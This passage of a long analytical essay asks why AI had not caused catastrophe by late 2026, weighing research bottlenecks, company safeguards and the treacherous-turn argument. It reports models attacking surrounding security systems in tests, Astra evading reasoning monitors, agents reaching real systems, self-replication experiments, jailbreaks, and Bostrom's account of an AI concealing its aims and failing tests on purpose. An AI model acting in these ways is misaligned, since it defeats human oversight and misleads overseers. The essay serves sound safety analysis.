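People who accept all these results still disagree about what comes next. Some think that research judgement, experiments and computing power will keep limiting progress however much code AI writes. Their best evidence comes from Anthropic, where engineers produce about 45 times as much code as in 2024 but the models improve about twice as fast. If a shortage of code had been holding research back, we would expect a much larger speedup.

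A discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa starts from the assumption that engineers used to spend half their time on code, and that every piece of progress takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if writing code took no time, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers were already producing eight times as much by the spring. Either they now use code in place of other work, by trying out ten ideas instead of thinking hard about one, or much of the extra code has little value, and probably both are true.

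Computing power also limits self-improvement. An AI might think of a thousand training methods in an afternoon, but testing them requires chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. After two more years at that rate, it would be spending around $640 billion a year. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the recent speedup. But growth at the usual rate still matters, because once it slows, AI will have to contribute more to keep progress at its present pace.

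The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had enough computing power, though, since they left much of their budget unspent. They lacked judgement, which training may be able to improve, but training cannot remove the need for experiments.

The other camp thinks that the process has started and is slow at first, as Amdahl's law would predict. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes the work of building AI as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each curve shows AI's progress at one kind of work, which it at first cannot do, then rapidly learns to do, and finally does as well as it can. Weak AI can help with the early kinds of work, but the later kinds need strong AI. On this view, AI has nearly finished the curve for coding and has just begun the one for research judgement.

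Anthropic has some evidence for such a climb. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, according to a Claude judge, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

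The company also argues that judgement matters less than it seems. It says that big ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. Two people had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and the agents closed 97%. This adds to the evidence that AI is very good at raising a score, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

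Mowshowitz takes METR's findings as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the curve of Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones, which people who stress bottlenecks deny.

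Experts disagreed about this before most of the evidence came in. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants expected automated research to accelerate dramatically and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published in November 2026, Ege Erdil was still among the more sceptical researchers. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was around 2040, but Erdil also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A one-in-five chance within about two years is worrying for something that might end human control, especially when the estimate comes from a sceptic.

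The bottlenecks are real, but they do not seem to be stopping progress. By METR's numbers, AI has already sped up its own development, though it is unclear whether the speedup will grow. This view is therefore a good explanation of why AI programming has not led to catastrophe so far, but a rather poor reason to expect the same in 2028. Fast progress would not by itself end human control, which also depends on what the resulting systems are disposed to do.

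### Measurements that would separate the two

The AI Futures Project uses a milestone that is much harder to inflate than the share of code that AI writes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company whose AI writes 99% of the code may still be far from that if the engineers who write the other 1% also decide what the rest should do. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was the middle of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was the middle of 2030. Reaching it would not settle the dispute, because engineering could be fully automated while limits on judgement and chips hold everything else back.

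The pace of progress is more informative, if researchers measure it repeatedly and adjust for growth in computing power. If progress stayed at twice the old rate for several years, that would suggest that AI gave research a large push and then met a limit. If it rose from two times the old rate to four and then to eight without a matching rise in spending, *s* would be larger than *h* and the explosion would be under way. METR's assessment is only one measurement, and it includes the one-time gain from coding agents first becoming useful.

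Experiments could test the limits one by one. A company could give two similar teams the same number of chips and let one of them use ten times as much AI labour. If that team learned little more than the other, computing power would be the bottleneck. The company could also take AI away from randomly chosen researchers for a month and compare their results with their colleagues', instead of asking researchers how much faster they think AI makes them. Companies may be reluctant to take AI away from their best researchers while competing with rivals.

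Research judgement is easier for outsiders to study, because they can repeat the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues on each new model. Each round needs new papers, since testing a model on a paper it has already read shows little about whether it could have found the answer itself. If papers by agents still get two out of six in 2028, after several more generations of models, there will be a strong case that judgement is a lasting bottleneck. If the original authors start accepting them, the remaining limits will be chips and the time experiments take. Anthropic redacted the best data on those limits.

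## The view that safeguards prevented the harm

Shortages of chips and research judgement limit AI regardless of what anyone intends, but AI developers and some of their critics think deliberate precautions also deserve credit for the lack of catastrophe. They argue that some of the abilities really were dangerous, and that people prevented harm by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what the models did, restricting the strongest ones and sometimes stopping work to repair a fault. If they are right, the lack of catastrophe so far is no reason to be less careful.

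A successful precaution looks just like a false alarm, a problem some writers call the prevention paradox. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, very little broke on the day, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that Italy and Russia had spent far less and very little broke there either. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on computers and used software that its makers had already repaired for everyone.

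The argument never quite ended, but both sides could compare places that had prepared with places that hadn't. A similar comparison is possible with AI because companies closely guard some capable models, while anyone can download others and remove their safeguards.

### How companies tie safeguards to abilities

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework that December. Both set precautionary thresholds, and each company tests its new models against the thresholds in its own policy.

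Under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, a model needed the protections of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) if it had reached a "capability threshold" or if Anthropic had not yet shown that it was well below one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

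Both companies therefore wrote their own thresholds and decide for themselves when a model has crossed one. To credit the safeguards, one has to show that the model had the ability and that harm would have occurred without the safeguards.

### Two biological thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of that level. ASL-3 protections are required for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but wanted to practise using them before they became necessary.

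Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections meant to stop people from misusing or stealing the model. To prevent misuse, separate AI classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls to guard against theft. One requires two people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. For example, if the weights took up a terabyte and data could leave at only a megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them all, which would give the company a good chance of noticing.

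These deployment measures covered little beyond extended help with weapons of mass destruction. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attempts to break into about thirty organisations, and the ASL-3 classifiers were not designed to detect this kind of misuse.

OpenAI reached its own "High" threshold for biological risk in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its user. The rating meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI admitted that it did "not have definitive evidence" of this, but turned on the safeguards anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised this caution in *Risky Business*. After the decision, OpenAI's argument for releasing its products depended on the safeguards working, because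 it could no longer rely on the model being too weak to help with a weapon.

The High rating soon became routine. By August 2026, OpenAI treated both GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity, and was giving new versions to ChatGPT users, including free users.

No biological attack causing mass death has followed either threshold crossing, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards prevented one. Neither company had established that its model could give the kind of help the company feared. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and those who do still need materials and laboratory skill. Both thresholds also mainly concerned human misuse, so even if the safeguards stopped an attack nobody knows about, that would not explain why no AI system has tried to take control.

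### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had much better evidence of danger in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the top rating for an unreleased model called Astra. By 1 September it had made up its mind. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

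- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and had turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release by several weeks. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and at first limited its advanced security work to a small group of testers. It also set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*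 (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which is substantial for a company short of chips. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

Three months later, the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports what Astra could do with its cyber safeguards switched off. The target was a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

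*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The institute agreed with OpenAI that both models deserved the Critical rating.

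This test, run with the safeguards switched off, showed that Astra had the ability. The biological cases lacked such evidence. The result rules out the simplest kind of false alarm, in which OpenAI imagined an ability that Astra did not have. It does not show that Astra could do the same to a well-run bank. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

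### How well the safeguards have worked

In OpenAI's own tests of Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also has to detect and restrict suspicious accounts.

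OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack, and tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Based on testing after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the agents were working with reduced safeguards during the attack. If OpenAI is right, the worst incident so far happened without the usual safeguards, as this view would predict.

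In September, however, the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. OpenAI had just called Astra its most aligned model. Both could be true, since a model can learn to respect explicit prohibitions and still behave badly in situations those prohibitions don't cover.

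Monitoring has also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Still, reading a model's reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard as the model gets better at controlling what it writes.

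Determined people have also defeated safeguards that were already in public use. The Decoder reported that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in their test. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Containment failed repeatedly in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Agents the institute was testing also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Containment cannot explain why these incidents stayed fairly small, because the models got past it. People stopped some of the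 activity once they noticed it, which counts as a safeguard, but it also helped a great deal that the agents were not trying to do anything worse.

### Self-copying, a declared red line

Company thresholds specify what protection an ability requires. A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, declaring that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

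Nine months later, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two models had crossed that red line. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a separate working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine of ten. In 2025 the team reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems.

The tests left out most of what would make self-copying dangerous. The researchers had given the models the tools they needed and put no serious obstacle in their way, so the task was closer to installing software than to escaping. A company's model would have to get its weights out of guarded servers, find somewhere to run and a way to pay for it, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. The first two models were also poor examples for a warning about escape, because their makers had already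 published the weights for anyone to download.

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute introduced in April 2025, separately tests the steps a model would need to complete to replicate itself. The best models of the time managed many of these steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

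Hardly anyone treated the Fudan result as an emergency, and no disaster came of it. This counts against the popular idea that a machine becomes unstoppable once it can copy itself. It does not show that the scientists in Beijing were wrong to worry, because a copy that a researcher requests and can delete is not much of a threat. The more serious threat is a closed model taking its own weights without permission, against which ordinary measures such as Anthropic's limit on outgoing data may give real protection. These measures are more important now than they were in 2024, since a model that can break into a hardened network is presumably also better at escaping from one.

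### Promises that changed

If safeguards prevented the harm, it matters whether companies kept the ones they had promised. Companies have revised several of those promises as their models approached the thresholds.

OpenAI's original framework covered persuasion, because a sufficiently persuasive model might manipulate people on a large scale. By early 2025 the company had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high". That April it removed the category (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) and said it would deal with the problem through its rules for users. EU law has since partly brought the subject back, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "systemic risks under the EU AI Act", and the European code of practice for that law lists harmful manipulation among them.

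The same revision loosened the rules on release. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), but would now consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so releasing Astra would not necessarily have broken it. But OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards reduced a Critical ability to a medium risk, a harder case than the one it made. In August 2026, with Astra close to the top level, OpenAI began rewriting the framework again.

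Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic had quietly narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements about a week before announcing ASL-3. Its security no longer had to withstand an employee who tried to steal the model weights and already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not so sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access, and he objected to weakening a requirement just before having to meet it. When Anthropic activated the protections, it listed "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it still had to work on.

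A safeguard that a company has dropped cannot explain why nothing went wrong afterwards, whether dropping it was evasion or honest revision. No catastrophe has come from AI persuasion since April 2025, so the old threshold was probably not preventing one.

The companies have also accepted some costly delays. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's new controls. OpenAI now supports "pacing the frontier" through joint action by AI companies and governments, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also called for a slower pace.

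### Capable models with few safeguards

Open-weight models are the closest parallel in AI to the countries that did little about the year-2000 bug. Their developers publish the weights, so users can run the models without a company monitoring them and can train away their refusals. One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The AI Security Institute found that this worked for open models that handle proteins, but that further training might undo it.

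In July 2026 the institute also reported that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026, so if the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open model of similar ability would have arrived between June and September.

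On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Someone reportedly used one such tool to break into systems at the European Commission. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts saw no increase in exploitation to match the huge number of flaws that AI was finding.

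This supports a modest version of the view. Where safeguards are weak, people do use AI to cause harm, so the safeguards on closed models probably prevent some crime. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that safeguards alone have prevented catastrophe. Models at the level of early 2026 are probably now available with few restrictions, and they have not caused mass deaths or taken control of anything. Company safeguards are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that abilities up to that level have not led to catastrophe.

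The comparison is much less informative about stronger abilities or harms that take longer to appear. A few months is not long to plan a serious attack, and a biological one could take years. Other people's precautions also limit the harm from open models. A DNA supplier that screens its orders protects the public whichever model a customer has used, and a software company that repairs a flaw protects everyone. Most importantly, no open model has yet matched Astra, so nobody knows what happens when a Critical ability is available to anyone.

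That may change soon. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and if open models lag by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute estimates, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. The Institute warned that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability, so an equivalent could take longer.

Suppose that an unguarded model of this kind would have a 30% chance of leading to a disaster each year if the ability is as dangerous as OpenAI's precautions imply, and no chance otherwise. Someone who starts out undecided should lower their confidence in the danger from 50% to 41% after one year without a disaster, and to 33% after two. Even then, the safeguards might be part of the reason no disaster occurred. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the strongest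 models to repair software before attackers have anything as good. If defenders use it well, software will be harder to attack by the time open models catch up, much as Italy benefited in 2000 from software that other people had already fixed.

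## The view that the dangerous level lies ahead, and what survival so far proves

If an open model as strong as Astra appeared in 2027 and a year passed without disaster, many pessimists would not be surprised, because they never expected disaster from such a model. They think AI becomes catastrophic at a level of ability that no system has reached yet, and that harmless systems below that level are poor evidence about what happens above it.

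In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) worry about a machine smarter than all of humanity put together, which could out-invent and outplot people and improve itself. They expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds one with anything like current methods. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of AI scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the AIs of that year did not worry them. Neither did those of early 2025, when they were writing. They found these systems shallow in a way they had trouble describing. For example, the systems could not form new long-term memories, had done little substantial science and had replaced few workers.

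Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when AI will reach the dangerous level. They compare their prediction to dropping an ice cube into hot water, where everybody knows the ice will melt even though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule. A page in their online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions but could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Forecasts about AI have been unstable. In 2021 users of Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049, and by 2023 they expected it in 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late to act.

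Their description of AI in early 2025 no longer fits the newest systems, because Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is substantial research by any standard. But they define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and a model that fails at most freelance jobs doesn't meet that definition. The absence of catastrophe up to December 2026 therefore doesn't contradict them.

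### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to expect that a good record could suddenly end. The 2014 passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* contains the story of crashing trucks and erring drones that Barnett's critic later quoted. By the end of the story, anyone who still objects to releasing the new AI is in a weak position. Alarmists have been wrong for years, large industries and many scientific careers depend on going ahead, and the AI has passed every test. Bostrom argued that the release could be fatal even so, because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

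Bostrom described how this treacherous turn could happen. An AI might work out that people will give it more freedom if it seems friendly, so it conceals its aims and behaves well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. It might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it has become. It might also malfunction in some interesting way and let its developers shut it down, expecting them to draw the wrong lesson and put too much trust in a successor with similar goals.

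The treacherous turn can also begin with honest good conduct. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and makes money until it is intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Its goal is the same, but it has found a better way to reach it. If people could still stop the AI, it may hide the idea for a while. Before it had the idea, it had nothing to hide, so even someone who could read its every thought would have found only a sincere wish to please.

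The honest version is harder to guard against in one respect, because better lie detectors would help reveal a plan the AI is concealing but not one it hasn't thought of yet.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) applies a similar argument to testing. It argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not naturally appear at "passively safe" levels of ability, where an AI could not do much damage whatever its goals. Developers usually get AI to work through trial and error, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in forcefully.

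In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the idea of a sharp line between a safe "before" and a deadly "after". The three are hardly neutral, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some situations but not in others. Developers would then have time to notice and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

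The attack on Hugging Face fits this picture fairly well. The agents were strong enough to break into another company but weak enough for that company to shut them out within days, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. But how much anyone can learn in the middle range depends on how long it lasts. MIRI cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI gets through the middle range that quickly, developers may have time for only a few rounds of repairs. Those repairs would also have to keep working on much more intelligent systems, and they might not, since the sponsor in Bostrom's example had no complaints until the very end.

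### Whether current models are biding their time

In the exchange about agency, Barnett and his critic agreed that chatbots were not just pretending to be nice. Barnett and colleagues have since made the point more broadly. They argue that when someone brings home-made cookies to the office, nobody seriously suspects poison without specific evidence that the colleague wants to kill people. Poisoning is still logically possible, and one could say that most conceivable motives for sharing cookies are not generous. Millions of people use AI every day, in all sorts of situations that were not in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

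This is a good answer to anyone who suspects today's chatbots of a secret plan. It is a weaker answer to the worry that today's chatbots are harmless and well-meaning but a more capable system may not be. People also trust a colleague partly because they have known many other colleagues and seen how they turned out, and no one has that experience with a superintelligence.

A decade earlier, John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, asked where suspicion of well-behaved machines would end in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He compared Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that since much suffering seems to serve no purpose, it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. "Sceptical theists" reply that humans cannot judge this, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding.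 Bostrom likewise argues that seeming safe does not show that an AI is safe, because a superintelligence may be following a longer-term plan than its testers can understand.

Danaher saw that Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn could lead to two opposite conclusions. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd as Bostrom presents it, since we would have to wonder whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already biding its time. People sensibly make plans without worrying about David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right but did not go far enough, and that we should shut down all AI research and hope no existing system has already crossed the threshold. As a reason for finding the second conclusion more persuasive, Danaher noted that testers see an AI only in a contrived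 environment.

The dilemma is less severe if evidence comes in degrees. Good behaviour is stronger evidence of good intentions when an AI with bad intentions would have been more likely to slip up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding hostile aims, and it passes five tests that a harmless model would always pass. Those results lower the chance to about 0.3% if a hostile model would be clumsy enough to give itself away in half of all tests, but only to 9.6% if it would be skilled enough to do so in just one test in a hundred.

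Watson was no cause for alarm, because it could not have planned anything of the kind. But the same tests become less informative with each generation of models. Astra is already harder to assess than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning. A clean test result is therefore less reassuring than it would have been in 2023, though this does not suggest that Astra is hiding anything.

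Bostrom thought there might be a short period, which he called the "conception of deception", between an AI first thinking of deceiving people and learning to hide the thought. The period has turned out to be quite long. MIRI points to a study from January 2024 in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret when people evaluated it, and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to improve its chances of release. More than two years later, agents were still writing in plain English that they knew an attack was out of bounds.

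MIRI complains that some observers see an AI perform a dangerous skill badly at first and conclude that the skill is harmless. The complaint is fair, since new skills usually start out weak. Still, clumsy misconduct gives people a warning, which Bostrom's story did not include. LessWrong's reference page *Treacherous Turn* contrasts the turn with a "sordid stumble", in which an AI reveals its bad values before it is clever enough to conceal them. According to the page, stumbles are less likely if many tasks reward an AI for becoming more capable but few reward it for having exactly a person's goals, because its abilities then improve faster than its values.

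AI's record from 2024 to 2026 looks more like a series of failures than the spotless record in Bostrom's story. This is evidence against the idea that misaligned AI will seem perfectly behaved until it attacks, but it does not rule out a later turn against humans. Developers train models to stop the bad behavior they notice, and MIRI warns that this can hide dangerous patterns of thought.

### How much a quiet year proves

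Even for people who cannot settle these arguments, survival alone is some evidence that an ability was harmless. Suppose 200 worlds have just built an AI with some new ability. In half of them the ability brings an 80% chance of catastrophe within a year, and in the other half it is harmless. A year later, 20 of the dangerous worlds and all 100 harmless ones have escaped catastrophe. People in a surviving world should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that theirs was dangerous from 50% to 20 in 120, or about 17%.

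If the dangerous worlds had a 5% chance of catastrophe instead, the figure would fall only to about 49%, and it would take 31 years without a catastrophe to bring it down to 17%. Somebody like Yudkowsky or Soares, who expected no catastrophe from the systems of 2023 to 2025, has no reason to revise their estimate because those years passed without one.

The calculation changes when the danger could begin at any of several levels of ability. Suppose someone expects ten more levels and gives each an 8% chance of being the one where AI becomes catastrophic, leaving a 20% chance that it never does. Suppose also, for simplicity, that catastrophe follows as soon as AI reaches the dangerous level. Each level that passes without catastrophe then rules out one possibility, and the probabilities of the others all rise by the same factor.

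| Quiet levels so far | AI never becomes catastrophic | Danger still lies ahead | The next level is the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| 3 | 26% | 74% | 11% |
| 6 | 38% | 62% | 15% |
| 9 | 71% | 29% | 29% |

After six levels without catastrophe, the chance that AI never becomes catastrophic has almost doubled and the total danger has fallen by nearly a quarter, but the next step is almost twice as dangerous as the first one was. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both cite correct figures from the same row of the table. The first two figures matter more to someone deciding how worried to be about AI in general, and the third matters more to someone deciding whether to train the next model.

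The pessimist's half depends on where the danger seemed to lie at the start. Suppose a second person also began with an 80% chance of danger but expected most of it early, with 20% on the first level, 71% on the first six combined and 4% on the seventh. After six quiet levels, this person should put only about 14% on the next level, less than they once put on the first, and 69% on AI never becoming catastrophic. A third person, who put nothing on the first six levels and 20% on each of the last four, has learned nothing from the quiet ones, and the next level is the first they feared. Much of the argument between optimists and pessimists comes from these different starting points. Survival so far should have calmed people who expected trouble from chatbots a good deal, but not people who always expected it from superintelligence.

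Nobody knows how many levels there are. Yudkowsky and Soares count jumps in AI ability in 2012, 2016, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and say they don't know how many more it will take to reach a dangerous one. If there were twenty levels, each with a 4% chance of being the dangerous one, the chance that none is dangerous would start at 20%. Passing six levels without catastrophe would raise that chance only to 26%, and the next level would carry a risk of about 5%.

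A dangerous level might also fail to cause a catastrophe immediately, because of safeguards or luck. In the earlier example, each of ten levels had an 8% chance of being the one at which AI becomes dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is only 50% at that level and at each one after it, then six levels without catastrophe leave a 13% chance that AI is already dangerous and people have been fortunate. The chance that AI never becomes dangerous rises only from 20% to 33%.

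### Whether survivors can learn from survival

Some people object to all of these sums on the grounds that nobody could have observed anything but survival. A simpler version of the objection concerns lists of past false alarms. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* criticises the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun for arguing that AI is probably safe because people overestimated the risks of other technologies. Such arguments list only technologies that we now use safely, which leaves out those that went badly. A sceptic could correct this by adding asbestos and leaded petrol, but no list could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it.

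Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, examined how this might affect estimates of risk. They wrote mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose future frequency scientists estimate by counting past cases. In their example, a planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their record. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times higher. The deadlier the eruption, the bigger this gap becomes. For events that nobody could survive, they concluded that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

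The post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives the popular form of the argument, which it criticises: we can't count surviving the Cold War as evidence of anything, because nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in 99% of possible worlds and we would still have been born in one of the others. By the same reasoning, the absence of an AI catastrophe would not be evidence of anything either, because however dangerous AI was, only survivors would be discussing the matter in December 2026.

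Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers, which are only part of what people fear from AI. An AI that killed a hundred million people, or took control of the world and kept its inhabitants alive, would leave billions of witnesses. Both would be catastrophes in the sense used here, and neither has happened.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow does not distort the estimate even there. He starts with an example that seems to support the shadow. Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish. She learns almost nothing about small fish from this, because the net could not have caught any. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks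 our existence is like the second net. Given that we are here, we should not be surprised that nothing has killed us, but the fact that we are here at all is evidence that the world is fairly safe.

Thomas makes the same point with centenarians. If you seek out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, you learn nothing from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack, but you would learn something about the diet if you chose ten young people who eat it at random and they all reached 100. Whether survival is informative depends on how the survivors were selected, and Thomas argues that it is informative in our case.

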